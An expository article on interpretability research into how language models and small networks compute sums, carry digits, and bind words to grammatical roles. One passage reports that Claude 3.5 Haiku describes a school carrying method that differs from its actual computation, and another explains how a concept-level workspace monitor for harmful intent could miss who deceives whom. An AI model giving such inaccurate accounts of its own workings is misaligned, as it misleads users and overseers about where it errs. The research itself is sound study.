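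The main obstacle was small errors that look like noise. An attention head's weights come from multiplying several matrices, and each matrix consists of a main pattern that the researchers understand plus one of these small errors. In the real network, the combined effect of the errors stays small, but a proof has to allow for them reinforcing each other at every multiplication. When Gross and colleagues simplified each matrix separately, the total error they had to allow for was orders of magnitude larger than the real one, which made the guarantee worthless.

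More layers make this worse. If each of ten layers could at most double an error, a proof would have to allow for a 1,024-fold increase, even if errors never grew in practice. Gross and colleagues suspect that there is often no short explanation of why noise doesn't build up. They suggest that future work might settle for estimates of typical behaviour instead of worst-case guarantees.

### Attempts at larger networks

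Proofs of this kind have helped to judge between rival explanations. Two research groups studied networks that are given two ways of reordering five objects and must name the single reordering that has the same effect as doing one and then the other. The groups published incompatible accounts of the algorithm, and researchers had no systematic criteria for choosing between them, as Ayonrinde and Jaburi (2025) point out in *Evaluating Explanations*. Wu, Jaburi and colleagues (2024), in *Towards a unified and verified understanding of group-operation networks*, tried to turn both accounts into proofs and got no useful guarantee of accuracy from either. They then proved a guarantee of at least 95 per cent accuracy for 45 per cent of the networks, using their own explanation, which draws on both accounts. Checking the proof took a third as long as checking every input. The guarantee was weaker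 for the other 55 per cent of networks, so the explanation may be incomplete for them.

Yip and colleagues extended the method to MLP layers, which Gross and colleagues' networks lacked. They showed that the neurons of a pizza network together approximate an integral, much as a row of thin rectangles approximates the area under a curve. From this they proved that the relative error of the approximation is at most 48 to 70 per cent, depending on the frequency, though the actual error is 3 to 5 per cent.

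People had to construct all of these proofs by hand for each kind of network. *Interactions between crosscoder features* (2026) outlines a way to derive such proofs automatically from a crosscoder, a second network that represents activations from many layers as combinations of a few recognisable features. On a story-writing model with 33 million parameters, the method gave a meaningful bound for a single MLP layer but not for the whole model. According to the paper, the method is not yet practical for large models.

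Researchers studying models such as GPT-2, Gemma and Llama often interpret a simpler stand-in trained to imitate part of the model, so they need to know how closely the two match. Ladner and Althoff (2026), in *The Misery of Mechanistic Interpretability*, computed guaranteed upper limits on the mismatch across a continuous range of inputs around a sentence, including versions with synonyms swapped in. In GPT-2, the mismatch grew in later layers until, in their view, the stand-in arguably no longer supported meaningful interpretation. Retraining one stand-in lowered the guaranteed limit by about 90 per cent, but only two or three of its 20 most active features provably stayed among the top 20 when the wording changed. They attribute this partly to the model itself, which changed its predicted next word in 21 per cent of cases after a single synonym swap. Their guarantees cover one layer at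 a time, because current verification software cannot handle a whole language model, and do not show that the model's answers are correct.

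## Adding and multiplying whole numbers

When a language model answers "226 − 68 =" with a single token and no written working, it has to do the whole calculation in one pass through its layers. Unlike the networks in the previous section, which trained only on arithmetic, a language model learns arithmetic along with everything else in its training text. Researchers who have looked inside such models describe the learned method as a collection of rules of thumb, an algorithm that works with angles, or a rough estimate combined with an exact last digit.

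Nearly all the evidence comes from small models, most with fewer than 10 billion parameters, that answer without tools or intermediate steps. Deployed systems are better at arithmetic and often pass larger calculations to a software tool, as Bolton, Tilaye and Day note in *Close enough?* (2026). The small models are still useful because researchers can inspect them and because they make enough mistakes to study.

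### Neurons that respond to patterns

*Arithmetic Without Algorithms* (Nikankin, Reusch and colleagues, 2024) studied the four basic operations in four models, mainly Llama3-8B, which treats each number of up to three digits as one token. A few attention heads copy the two numbers and the operator to the final position. The MLP layers in the second half of the network then produce the answer there.

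An MLP layer contains thousands of neurons, units that each respond to some pattern and add a fixed vector to the activation, scaled by the strength of the response. About 200 neurons per layer, or 1.5 per cent, were enough for the model to answer correctly. One of them responds to subtractions whose result lies between 150 and 180, and raises the scores of numbers in that range. Others respond to remainders, such as whether the first number is even, or to patterns of digits. Each makes a small difference to the score of 158, but the differences add up. A rule for this range and a rule for results ending in 8 would together narrow the choice to 158, 168 and 178.

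An automatic procedure matched 91 per cent of the important neurons to such a rule. To check that the model depends on the rules, Nikankin and colleagues switched off all the neurons for one rule at a time. Accuracy started at about 95 per cent and fell by an average of 29 percentage points on questions to which the rule applied. It fell less on other questions. In another model, Pythia-6.9B, switching off just 25 relevant neurons per layer brought accuracy close to zero.

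This "bag of heuristics" explains right answers better than wrong ones. In a sample of 50 questions the model got right and 50 it got wrong, the wrong ones had more relevant neurons, the opposite of what we would expect if the model failed for lack of rules. Those neurons contributed slightly less in total to the correct answer, but that is close to restating that the model got the answer wrong. The account suggests that the model will succeed on some questions and fail on others, but it doesn't show which.

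Heuristics do predict errors in a related task, comparing quantities with units. For example, 110 cm is shorter than 1.2 m, even though 110 is the larger number. Sasaki, Kamoda and colleagues (2026), in *Language Models Compare Quantities Using Number-specific and Unit-specific Heuristics*, found that models did well when one quantity was much larger than the other and poorly when the two were close, where the larger number often has the smaller unit. In close comparisons of metric lengths, which number was larger and which unit was larger together accounted for 76 per cent of the variation in Qwen3-4B-Base's preference between the two answers, while the actual difference in length accounted for 2 per cent.

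### Numbers on a helix

Kantamneni and Tegmark (2025), in *Language Models Use Trigonometry to Do Addition*, tested three models on all 10,000 sums of two whole numbers from 0 to 99. GPT-J got 80.5 per cent right, Pythia-6.9B 77.2 per cent and Llama3.1-8B 98.0 per cent. All three represented numbers in a similar way. They place each number on a straight line according to its size, and on four circles that repeat every 2, 5, 10 and 100 numbers. The number a therefore has nine coordinates, which are a itself and, for each period T, cos(2πa/T) and sin(2πa/T). The line and any one of the circles together form a helix. On the helix that repeats every 10 numbers, the numbers 6, 16 and 26 lie directly above one another, as on a spiral staircase.

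To add two numbers, the models combine their angles, much as the small networks did with the clock method. For 36 + 59, adding the angles for 6 and 9 on the circle of period 10 gives the angle for 5, the last digit of 95. The circle of period 2 shows that the answer is odd, and the line and the circle of period 100 give its approximate size. In GPT-J, attention heads mostly in layers 9 to 14 move the two numbers to the final position, MLP layers 14 to 18 build the helix for their sum, and later layers convert it into an answer.

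To test whether GPT-J uses these coordinates, Kantamneni and Tegmark gave it a sum such as 12 + 59 and replaced the activation for 12 with an activation for 36 rebuilt from the nine coordinates alone. At the most effective layer, such swaps raised the score of the new correct answer by 7.2 on average. Swapping in the complete activation raised it by 8.3, and a standard compression to nine dimensions raised it by 6.1. Swapping in a helix fitted to the numbers in shuffled order did not have this effect, so the result does not come merely from having nine adjustable coordinates.

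The helix fits other tasks less well. It did worse than the standard compression when GPT-J multiplied by 1.5, divided by 5 and dropped the remainder, or solved a simple equation. The model probably uses additional structure for those tasks.

### 36 + 59 in Claude 3.5 Haiku

In March 2025, Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues at Anthropic traced how a commercial model, Claude 3.5 Haiku, computes a sum (*On the Biology of a Large Language Model*). They used a stand-in network whose units, called features, are easier to interpret than the model's own neurons. For a given prompt, they worked out which features influenced which others on the way to the answer.

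Researchers found that a language model computes 36 + 59 along two parallel paths. One path estimates the size of the sum by adding something near 36 to something near 60, which gives about 92. The other path determines the last digit. It contains a feature for "a number ending in 6 plus a number ending in 9", which makes answers ending in 5 more likely, like an entry in a memorised table of one-digit sums. The number nearest to 92 that ends in 5 is 95. Neither path carries a digit, because the estimate already covers the whole sum. If the estimate fell below 90, the nearest number ending in 5 would be 85, so this mechanism should produce some answers that are off by exactly ten.

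When Lindsey and colleagues asked the model how it had got 95, it described the school method of adding the ones, carrying the 1, and adding the tens. They also traced how the model produced 95 in that conversation and found the same features as before. They point out that a model learns to explain arithmetic by imitating explanations in its training text, but learns to do arithmetic through a different process. A user who relied on the explanation would misjudge where the model is likely to make mistakes.

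The last-digit feature also works outside explicit sums. It responds in citations of the journal *Polymer*, where volume 36 appeared in 1995, because the volume number ends in 6 and the year before the first volume ends in 9. When the researchers replaced it with the feature for 9 + 9, the predicted year changed from 1995 to 1998. The algorithm account predicts that a component will do the same job on such different content. However, the evidence comes from selected successes, since the method gave satisfying insight for only about a quarter of the prompts the researchers tried. The stand-in model also only approximates the real one.

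### One mechanism at different levels of detail

These descriptions overlap. The neuron for results between 150 and 180, Claude's estimate of about 92 and the straight line in the helix all carry information about size. A neuron for numbers ending in 8, Claude's feature for 6 + 9 and the circle of period 10 all carry information about the last digit. Researchers still disagree about whether the pieces form a system. Nikankin and colleagues describe an unordered collection of rules, while Kantamneni and Tegmark describe a definite algorithm.

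Feucht, Haklay and colleagues (2026), in *Arithmetic in the Wild*, connected the two descriptions in Llama-3.1-8B. They identified 28 neurons in layer 18, about 0.2 per cent of that layer's neurons, that perform most of the layer's computation for addition. Each neuron alone looks like a heuristic, since it might respond to every tenth sum. But the neurons fall into groups with periods of 2, 5, 10, 20, 50 and 100, and each group writes to the circle with the same period. Each neuron in a group contributes an arrow on that circle, whose length depends on the question, and the arrows add up to one that points to the answer's position on the circle. For 18 + 4, the group with period 10 points to 2, the last digit of 22.

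Switching off these neurons cut accuracy on addition from 95 to 24 per cent, while switching off all the others in the layer cut it only to 86 per cent. In this model, then, the helix describes what the heuristic neurons compute together, so calling its method of addition "unordered" understates its structure. Feucht and colleagues caution that other models may work differently.

The same neurons also help with calendar questions. Asked for the month six months after August, the model first computes 6 + 8 = 14 and then converts 14 into February. The researchers showed this by copying part of the activation into an ordinary addition prompt, where the model often answered 14. For offsets of up to a year, the model got 82 per cent of month questions right, and most of its errors came when the answer passed December. Even on questions it got wrong, such as twenty months after October (30, or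 June), the copied activation produced the correct sum 63 per cent of the time. In those cases the model had added correctly but failed to convert the sum into the right month, which is the kind of error the algorithm account predicts.

A model's accuracy also depends on the form of the question. In *Are Arithmetic Heuristic Neurons Form-Invariant?*, Naganna, Sijan and Kalita (2026) report that Llama-3-8B got 75.4 per cent of a set of multiplications right in ordinary notation, 96.9 per cent as Python code and 65.3 per cent as word problems. They found that the model uses a shared core of heuristic neurons for all three forms, rather than a separate circuit for each. When the model got a calculation right in one form and wrong in another, they copied the shared neurons' activations from the successful run into the failed one. This corrected more than 97 per cent of failed additions and subtractions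 and 80 to 85 per cent of failed multiplications. Copying the same number of randomly chosen neurons corrected almost none.

The figures make the repair look more surprising than it is, because the copied activations came from a run that had already produced the answer. The repair shows that the shared neurons carry the result in every form, but does not explain why the wording sometimes disrupts them. The neurons also do not all behave the same way in each form, since on average only 31 per cent of them fell into exactly the same categories of heuristic in all three.

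### Carrying as rounding

Carrying hardly comes up in these studies, because Llama and GPT-J handle a number such as 36 or 226 as a single token. Qwen3 models read and write one digit at a time, which makes carrying awkward because language models write from left to right, and the first digit may depend on columns they haven't reached yet. People avoid this problem by adding from right to left, so each carry is ready when they need it.

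Wen, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *The Shape of Addition*, propose that the model estimates the carry as a continuous quantity and then rounds it down. They call the quantity the carry potential. If r₁ is the sum of the digits in the next column to the right, r₂ the sum in the column after that, and so on, the carry potential is:

Φ = r₁/10 + r₂/100 + r₃/1000 + …

In 123 + 392 + 136, the tens column adds up to 2 + 9 + 3 = 14 and the units column to 3 + 2 + 6 = 11. The potential for the hundreds digit is therefore 1.4 + 0.11 = 1.51, which rounds down to a carry of 1. The hundreds column adds up to 1 + 3 + 1 = 5, so the hundreds digit of the answer, 651, is 5 + 1 = 6.

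In what Wen and colleagues call the noisy quantization model, the network works with Φ plus an error drawn from a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation s. It picks the wrong carry if this error pushes the estimate past a whole number. Let d be the fractional part of Φ, and let Q(z) be the probability that a standard normal variable exceeds z. Then the chance of a wrong carry is:

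P(error) = Q(d/s) + Q((1 − d)/s)

The first term is the chance that the estimate drops below the correct whole number, which makes the digit one too low. The second is the chance that it reaches the next whole number, which makes the digit one too high. Wen and colleagues estimate s at about 0.05 for Qwen3-4B. The table uses this value for five similar sums.

| Sum | Carry potential at the hundreds | Correct carry | Predicted error rate |
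|---|---|---|---|
| 123 + 339 + 136 = 598 | 0.98 | 0 | 34% |
| 123 + 343 + 136 = 602 | 1.02 | 1 | 34% |
| 123 + 346 + 136 = 605 | 1.05 | 1 | 16% |
| 123 + 351 + 136 = 610 | 1.10 | 1 | 2% |
| 123 + 392 + 136 = 651 | 1.51 | 1 | practically 0% |

For a potential of 1.51, d is 0.51, and the model's estimate would have to be off by about ten standard deviations for the carry to be wrong. For 1.02, d is 0.02, which is less than half a standard deviation, so the model should get about a third of such carries wrong. The three-digit sums only illustrate the formula, since the estimate of s comes from ten-digit numbers.

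"Noise" here means variation between different sums with the same potential, and the one in three is a proportion of those sums. Wen and colleagues always took the token with the highest score, so the model gives the same answer every time it sees the same sum. Asking again would not reveal the mistake, and the model would get full marks on a test of consistency.

### Testing the rounding account

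Wen and colleagues asked Qwen3-4B to add three ten-digit numbers in each of 10,000 problems. Errors clustered where the potential was close to a whole number and almost disappeared halfway between whole numbers. The formula accounted for 80 per cent of the variation in the error rate (R² = 0.80). This comparison covers only digits that were wrong by one, but these made up 93 per cent of the errors at the position where the researchers counted them. The pattern differs for the first and last digits of an answer.

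Two other models, Qwen3-8B and Gemma-3-4B, showed the same pattern with a slightly looser fit. The noise rose from 0.05 when adding three numbers to 0.12 for four and 0.25 for five. At 0.25, even the safest potential, halfway between two whole numbers, should give a wrong carry about 5 per cent of the time.

Wen and colleagues also intervened on the model's activations, because a good fit to the errors does not prove that the model contains a carry potential. They took columns whose digits sum to a number ending in 3, where the correct digit is 4 with a carry of 1 and 5 with a carry of 2. They pushed activations along the line between typical carry-1 cases and typical carry-2 cases. A correct 5 with a potential of 2.36 changed to 4 only after a push of about 0.5, while a wrong 5 with a potential of 1.96 changed to the correct 4 after a push of 0.1.

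The account predicts this order, but the researchers illustrated it with only four cases. They also applied the push in the final layer, just before the output, where the same direction helps decide between the tokens "4" and "5". The test is therefore stronger evidence that the errors are close calls than that a carry signal causes them.

Wen and colleagues found stronger evidence by trying to repair the errors. They trained one probe to read the last digit of the column sum and another to estimate the carry potential. If the model's digit did not match the column sum plus any plausible carry, they replaced it. This raised the share of correct digits from 86.3 to 89.6 per cent, and of completely correct answers from 28.1 to 32.4 per cent. It fixed about 30 per cent of the wrong digits and introduced errors in about 2 per cent of the right ones. Telling the model that a step looked incorrect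 and asking it to redo the step lowered the share of correct digits to 79.9 per cent.

The gain is modest because the probe for the carry is unreliable near a boundary. Supplying the true carry and using the probe only for the column sum gave 96.0 per cent correct digits. Supplying the true column sum and using the probe only for the carry gave 90.5 per cent. The model mostly adds each column correctly but is less reliable at computing the carry.

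### Where the account stops

Long multiplication also involves adding columns and carrying, so the same account might apply to it. In October 2026, Bolton and colleagues tested this on 16,991 multiplications, from one-digit numbers up to three-digit by four-digit numbers. For products of two-digit numbers in Qwen3.5-2B, the formula's best fit had an R-squared of −1.74, which means it predicted worse than a flat line at the average error rate.

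One possible reason is that carries vary much more in multiplication. With three numbers to add, the carry potential always stays below 3. In 99 × 99, the tens column contains 81 + 81 = 162, and the carry from the units column adds 8, so the carry potential at the hundreds is 17. Accuracy still generally fell as the number of carries rose, but the errors did not cluster around whole numbers.

Of the 3,542 tens digits that Qwen3.5-2B got wrong, 92.7 per cent had the same parity as the correct digit (both even or both odd). Random wrong digits would match about 44 per cent of the time, because four of the nine possible wrong digits have the right parity. For 37 × 48 = 1776, a typical error would be 1756 or 1796, and 1766 would be unusual. This contradicts the rounding account, because a carry that is wrong by one always changes the digit's parity.

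The helix suggests an explanation, since a model that represents numbers on several circles could get a number's position wrong on the circle of period 10 but right on the circle of period 2. Bolton and colleagues favour an explanation along these lines, but they looked only at the answers and leave interventions on the model to future work. The pattern changed again in the longest products, where 64 per cent of the errors in the ten-thousands column and 85 per cent in the hundred-thousands column were off by one, as carrying errors would be.

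Other models showed the parity pattern more weakly or not at all. The share of wrong answers with the correct parity was 69.5 per cent in Qwen3.5-0.8B and 67.9 per cent in Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B, while Llama-3.2-3B and Gemma 4 E2B were at chance. Accuracy alone does not explain the differences. Qwen3.5-0.8B got 60.8 per cent of the products right, compared with 56.4 per cent for the larger model from the same family, but its errors kept parity much less often. One model's error pattern is therefore not a reliable guide to which digits to trust in another.

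### A carry that the format makes learnable

Transformers may still be able to learn to carry. In *Separators Make Carry Propagation Learnable*, Satariyan, Cousin and Biau (2026) trained networks with 4.8 million parameters to multiply two four-digit numbers without written steps. The network got 1 per cent of the answers completely right when the digits were run together. When there was a space between the digits, three networks got 89, 80 and 78 per cent completely right.

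A network predicts each token from the position before it. When digits follow one another directly, that position has to represent one digit while the network computes the next. The researchers suggest that a space between digits has no value to represent, so the network can use its position to prepare the next digit. The middle digits of the answer took longest to learn, since they depend on the most pairs of input digits and on the largest carries.

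At each of these spaces, Satariyan and colleagues found the incoming carry encoded as an angle on a ring. They tested its role by swapping activations between problems that had different carries but nearly always the same column sum. In the thousands column, replacing the activation at that one space after the fifth of six layers changed the digit to the one required by the other carry in up to 84 per cent of cases. Because the column sums matched, this test can't distinguish whether the network stores the carry itself or the column sum with the carry already added. In some of the middle columns, the network first assembles the carry at a neighbouring space, and swapping a single activation had only a partial effect.

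Almost all of this network's remaining errors were off by one in the middle digits, as expected if it sometimes gets a carry wrong. Satariyan and colleagues see no conflict between this network and the bag of heuristics in large pretrained models, because those models never trained on a format that gives the carry its own place.

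## Words and their roles: symbolic structure inside the vectors

Order doesn't matter when adding 36 and 59, but 4 − 7 differs from 7 − 4, and "cats chase dogs" differs from "dogs chase cats". A plain sum of word vectors is the same in any order, so it cannot record these differences. A network must record which word fills which position as well as which words are present, and cognitive scientists call this the binding problem.

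In the symbolic account, the network pairs a vector for each word, the filler, with a vector for its position, the role. If it instead learned a separate vector for every combination, such as "cats as subject" and "cats as object", 10,000 words and 10 positions would require 100,000 unrelated vectors, and learning about walruses as subjects would not help it with walruses as objects.

### Multiplying letters by places

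In 1990, Smolensky worked out a way to combine fillers and roles, the tensor product representation. It multiplies every number in the filler's vector by every number in the role's vector. This gives a grid of products for each pair, and the grids are then added up:

encoding = f₁ ⊗ r₁ + f₂ ⊗ r₂ + …

Here f is a filler vector, r is a role vector, and ⊗ is the multiplication that produces a grid. Suppose the letter A has the vector (1, 2) and B has (3, 1), while first place has (1, 0) and second place has (1, 1). The table gives the two rows of each grid.

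| String | Letter in first place | Letter in second place | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| AB | (1, 0), (2, 0) | (3, 3), (1, 1) | (4, 3), (3, 1) |
| BA | (3, 0), (1, 0) | (1, 1), (2, 2) | (4, 1), (3, 2) |

The letter vectors add up to (4, 3) in either order, but the two grids are different. To recover a letter, we multiply the grid by a vector whose dot product is 1 with the role we want and 0 with the other. For first place, that vector is (1, −1). Multiplying the grid for AB by this vector gives 4 − 3 = 1 and 3 − 1 = 2, which is the vector for A. Multiplying the grid for BA by it gives 4 − 1 = 3 and 3 − 2 = 1, which is the vector for B.

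This readout is exact only if no role vector is a combination of the others, and with two numbers per role, at most two roles can meet that condition. If third place had the vector (0, 1), reading the first letter of ABB would give (−2, 1), which is neither A nor B. Large models have thousands of numbers in each activation, so they can represent many more roles, and the readout can stay accurate even when roles overlap a little.

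### Replacing activations with an equation

Nobody builds this scheme into ordinary neural networks. To find out whether training produces it anyway, McCoy and colleagues use a method called DISCOVER. They first choose a hypothesis about the roles, such as "position counted from the left". They then search for the filler vectors, role vectors, matrix W and offset b that bring the following expression as close as possible to the network's activation h:

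h ≈ W(f₁ ⊗ r₁ + f₂ ⊗ r₂ + …) + b

Finally, they replace the real activation with the result of this equation and check whether the rest of the network still produces the right output.

They began with small networks of four designs, which they trained to copy, reverse or interleave lists of up to six letters. Roles that gave each letter's position from both ends of the list fitted best. When the equation replaced the real activations, average accuracy was 97.3 per cent in the worst of the twelve combinations of design and task, and above 99 per cent in the others. Roles that identified each letter's place by its neighbours did worse, although there were 729 of them instead of 21, so the good fit does not simply come from having many parameters. Giving all letters the same role failed on these tasks, but worked fairly well for networks trained to put letters in alphabetical order, where the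 original order doesn't matter.

McCoy and colleagues then studied seven large language models, including Llama-3.1-8b, Gemma-3-27b and GPT-OSS-20b, an open model from OpenAI. They examined the activation at the full stop because that is the earliest point at which the model has processed the whole sentence. A separate network learned to reconstruct the sentence from this activation. For simple sentences such as "The spy helped the poet", it made no mistakes, whether it was given the real activations or the equation's version of them. For sentences with more varied grammar, roles based on word order fitted better than roles based on syntax.

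This shows that the information is arranged by role. But a newly trained network extracted it, so the language models themselves might not use the arrangement.

### Moving a word inside GPT-OSS

To test that, McCoy and colleagues gave GPT-OSS six tasks and let it produce the answers itself. The tasks were arithmetic, syllogisms, predicting the output of short Python programs, and three ways of rewriting a sentence: making it passive, changing its tense and turning it into a question. They replaced every activation that varied with the input, in all 25 layers. In the best-fitting equation, each token's activation holds that token and all the earlier ones, with roles specific to the task, such as "adjective describing the object".

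GPT-OSS normally got 76 per cent of the syllogisms and 94 per cent of the passive sentences right, and more than 96 per cent on each of the other tasks. With the equation in place, the largest drop in accuracy was 2.4 percentage points, in arithmetic. But these figures cover only the share of correct answers. The model may have got different questions wrong in the two conditions, so the equation may describe its successes better than its failures.

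The equation also makes it possible to edit part of an activation. To turn "The spy helped the clever poet" into "The clever spy helped the poet", the researchers subtract one pair and add another:

new h = h − (clever as object adjective) + (clever as subject adjective)

They make a matching change at every later token whose activation should also contain the word. If GPT-OSS uses these roles, it should then answer as if it had read the second sentence. They tried 31 kinds of edit, 100 times each, and the table gives the success rates for some of them.

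| Edit | Success rate |
|---|---|
| Change one number in an arithmetic problem | 97.8% |
| Swap two numbers in an arithmetic problem | 97.8% |
| Move a letter from one Python list to another | 95.0% |
| Move an adjective from the object to the subject | 98.0% |
| Move a phrase such as "near the actor" in the same way | 89.2% |
| Move a clause such as "who the poet advised" in the same way | 95.8% |
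| Average over all 31 kinds | 90.3% |

When the researchers edited only the activation at the word itself, replacing one word with another still worked almost as well, but moving a word to a new role worked much less often. GPT-OSS seems to store a word's identity mostly at the word itself and to spread information about structure over the tokens that follow.

These edits might change only a word's position, not its grammatical role. McCoy and colleagues tested this with pairs of sentences in which an adjective moves between the same two positions but its role changes in different ways. In "The dancer behind the popular tutor recognizes the librarian", moving "popular" from fifth to eighth position makes it describe the object, "librarian". In "The dancer recognizes the popular tutor behind the librarian", the same move shifts it from the object, "tutor", to "librarian" in the phrase that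 follows. If only position mattered, an edit made for one sentence should also work on the other.

In sentences with a phrase like "behind the tutor", these mismatched edits worked at most 7 per cent of the time, while matched edits worked at least 94 per cent. In sentences with relative clauses, mismatched edits worked up to 61 per cent of the time. GPT-OSS clearly uses grammatical role, but its representation of more complex sentences may still depend partly on word order.

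### Pairs left out of the fit

Edits could also succeed under the wasteful scheme with a separate vector for every combination, because the fit could have learned each of those vectors. McCoy and colleagues therefore left some pairs out when fitting the equation. For example, they might include "scientist" in other roles but never as a subject, and then test the equation on sentences where a scientist is the subject. The equation can only work for unseen pairs if the network combines words and roles in a regular way. They confirmed this on two networks whose internal schemes they had chosen. The equation extended to unseen pairs in the network that used tensor products and failed completely in the one with a separate vector for each pair.

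If an input contains n unseen pairs, a fit that does not generalise can still place all the familiar words correctly, and a random arrangement of the rest will be right once in n! tries, or once in 120 for five pairs. In three large models, the equation was right 86 to 90 per cent of the time with five unseen pairs. With two unseen pairs, guessing would be right 50 per cent of the time. The equation for GPT-OSS was then right 94 per cent of the time on syllogisms and about 100 per cent on code and the three language tasks, but 43 per cent on arithmetic.

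These scores come from the examples used to tune the fit, so they may be slightly high. The fit also needed a penalty for using more dimensions than necessary; without it, accuracy on the five unseen pairs was zero in all three models. The result still stands, because no penalty could have produced correct predictions if the models' activations had no regular pattern. But a good fit on familiar pairs is weak evidence that the pattern is general.

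### What the equation leaves out

An equation for the activations describes their structure but not the procedure that produces or uses them. McCoy and colleagues compare their work to describing the structure of a feather without explaining how feathers grow. For 7 + −6 × 3, the equation specifies how GPT-OSS represents the numbers and operators, but it gives no steps for multiplying before adding. The equation also does not uniquely identify the model's roles. Positions counted from both ends contain all the information in positions counted from the left, so roles based on both ends would also fit a network that counted only from the left.

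Part of the activation also remains unexplained. In *A Unifying Perspective on Language Model Representations*, Zhang and McCoy (2026) fitted the same kind of equation to sentences such as "the actor will see the chef". It explained more than 90 per cent of the variation in activations in models designed to summarise whole sentences, but for language models they could report only that it explained more than 60 per cent.

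Zhang and McCoy then tested whether this partial description could reproduce the results of other methods. In one method, researchers take an activation from a sentence about a linguist, paste it into a run on the same sentence about an actor, and check whether the model now names the linguist. Zhang and McCoy used their equation to calculate the difference between the two activations instead of running the model on both sentences. Across layers and tokens, the effects of the calculated and real swaps had a correlation above 0.999 in three language models. This supports the equation's account of how the subject is represented. But each calculated swap started from a real activation and changed only the part the equation describes, so the unexplained variation stayed in place and could still have been necessary for a correct answer.

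McCoy and colleagues favour Smolensky's view that neural networks only approximate symbol systems. The edits' average success rate of 90.3 per cent fits this view, since edits to an exact symbol system should always work. They also cite a test in which a separate network reconstructed varied sentences from GPT-OSS's activations at the full stop. It got 71 per cent of the sentences exactly right from the real middle-layer activations, but 96 per cent from the equation's version of them. They think this is because the real activations imperfectly follow a pattern that the equation follows precisely.

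A simpler reason for some of the improvement is that the equation is given the correct words and positions, so it can restore details that the real activation has blurred or lost. Under either explanation, the equation would make fewer mistakes than the model. McCoy and colleagues leave open whether the activations' deviations from the equation are noise or help the model handle the less regular parts of language.

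### Concepts without roles

Some parts of an activation may carry roles while others carry only concepts. In July 2026, Wes Gurnee and colleagues described a "workspace", a part of a model's activations that researchers can translate into words. It accounts for 6 to 7 per cent of the activations' variation. Researchers have proposed monitoring it for signs of harmful intentions, but a list of active concepts might be the same for "the model plans to deceive the user" and "the user plans to deceive the model".

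*A Bag of Concepts?* (Dawlah, McMillin and colleagues, 2026) tested whether the workspace records who does what to whom. The researchers gave three models sentences about pairs such as a doctor and a nurse, varying who acted, who was mentioned first and the sentence structure. They then tested whether a probe could classify a given person as the one acting or not, a task where guessing would be right half the time.

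| Part of the activation | Accuracy across the three models |
|---|---|
| Whole activation | 97.5–98.9% |
| Everything except the workspace | 94.9–98.4% |
| Random part of the same size as the workspace | 58.9–64.3% |
| Workspace | 57.3–58.7% |

The models therefore represent the roles, but almost entirely outside the workspace, the part that is easiest to put into words. A monitor that read only the workspace could find the right concepts but miss who was deceiving whom.

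The evidence that the models do not use the workspace for roles is weaker. In Gemma-3-27B-IT, removing the ten most active workspace directions at the person's name cut accuracy on questions about roles from 99 to 74 per cent, while accuracy on matching people to descriptions of their jobs stayed at 92 per cent. Qwen3.6-27B showed no such drop. In Gemma-3-12B, removing the directions at the name lowered accuracy on both tasks, so the test could not isolate an effect on roles. Pushing activations along a supposed role direction changed the models' role assignments no more than control pushes did. But a separate check of the editing method failed in all three models, so the edits may have been too weak.

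The probes also transferred poorly to new pairs of people. A probe that read the whole activation at the end of the sentence was right only 28 per cent of the time on a new pair after training on the others. Tensor products explain part of this. The difference between "doctor as agent" and "doctor as patient" depends on the vector for "doctor" as well as on the roles, so a simple probe trained on doctors may not work for drivers. But tensor products do not explain why the probe did worse than guessing.

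### From words to variables and back

Researchers have traced a procedure that uses roles in a simpler task, continuing a pattern of arbitrary words. After "pen cup pen" and "lake fog lake", which follow the pattern ABA, the continuation of "door moon" is "door". If the examples had been "pen cup cup" and "lake fog fog", the pattern would be ABB and the answer "moon". Remembering which words usually occur together does not help, because the words are arbitrary.

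Yang, Campbell and colleagues (2025), in *Emergent Symbolic Mechanisms Support Abstract Reasoning in Large Language Models*, found that Llama3-70B gets 95 per cent of such problems right after two examples. They identified three groups of attention heads that do most of the work:

- In early layers, "symbol abstraction" heads compare the third word of each example with the first two and mark it as an A or a B.
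- In middle layers, "symbolic induction" heads use the marks from the examples to predict whether an A or a B comes next.
- In later layers, "retrieval" heads find the word that has this role in the unfinished example and make it the likely answer.

To show that the early heads pass on a word's role rather than the word itself, Yang and colleagues compared examples like "pen cup pen" and "cup pen pen". Both end in "pen", but its role is A in the first and B in the second. When they copied the heads' output at that final word from one run to the other, the model moved towards the answer required by the other pattern. Switching off the most important heads in any of the three groups quickly brought the probability of the right answer close to zero, but switching off the less important heads had the same effect only when almost all of them were off.

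The copying experiments used only 20 prompts, all of which the model had answered correctly, so they explain how it succeeds but not why it fails on 5 per cent of problems. It may fail because the marks for A and B still contain some information about the particular words. Yang and colleagues suggest that this might also explain why models reason better about some content than other content, as with the syllogisms about apples. A fully abstract variable would not cause this difference.

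### New combinations and unfamiliar parts

The experiments with unseen pairs do not directly test the symbolic account's prediction about familiar words in new roles, because McCoy and colleagues withheld the pairs only from their equation, not from the models' training. GPT-OSS's training data almost certainly included many sentences with scientists as subjects.

When researchers do withhold combinations from training, networks often fail on them. McCoy and colleagues cite a 2020 study by Najoung Kim and Tal Linzen in which networks that had seen "hedgehog" only as a subject often made mistakes when it was an object. They suggest that training may give a network regular representations only for the combinations it has encountered. For example, a table of word vectors can place "king", "man" and "woman" in a neat pattern, but if "queen" never appeared in training, training won't have moved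 its vector into the matching position.

Li and Webb (2026) found in *What drives the emergence of symbolic mechanisms in large language models?* that training data can determine which outcome occurs. They trained small networks from scratch on ABA and ABB patterns and varied how many tokens appeared in only one role. They then swapped the internal marks for A and B and counted how often the answer switched to the other pattern. With no restrictions on roles, the answer switched 98 per cent of the time. When every token had a fixed role, it almost never switched, although the networks still answered ordinary test questions almost perfectly.

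The difference showed when Li and Webb reversed the roles, so that tokens seen only as A in training now appeared as B. Networks trained on 100 tokens with fixed roles failed, but those trained with much larger vocabularies succeeded even if every token had a fixed role in training. More varied rules also helped. With 100 tokens and no fixed roles, the swap changed 5 per cent of answers after training on two rules and 95 per cent after training on ten. The network's design mattered much less, since even networks without attention heads developed variables that passed the swapping test.

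These networks were small and applied the rule differently from Llama3-70B, so the exact thresholds do not apply to large models. But the results suggest that large models should usually handle new combinations of common words correctly, because most of these words appear in many roles in the training data. Errors are more likely with a name or technical term that nearly always appears in the same role, and a test made up of typical sentences would not reveal them. A better test is to swap the two names in a question and check that the answer changes accordingly.

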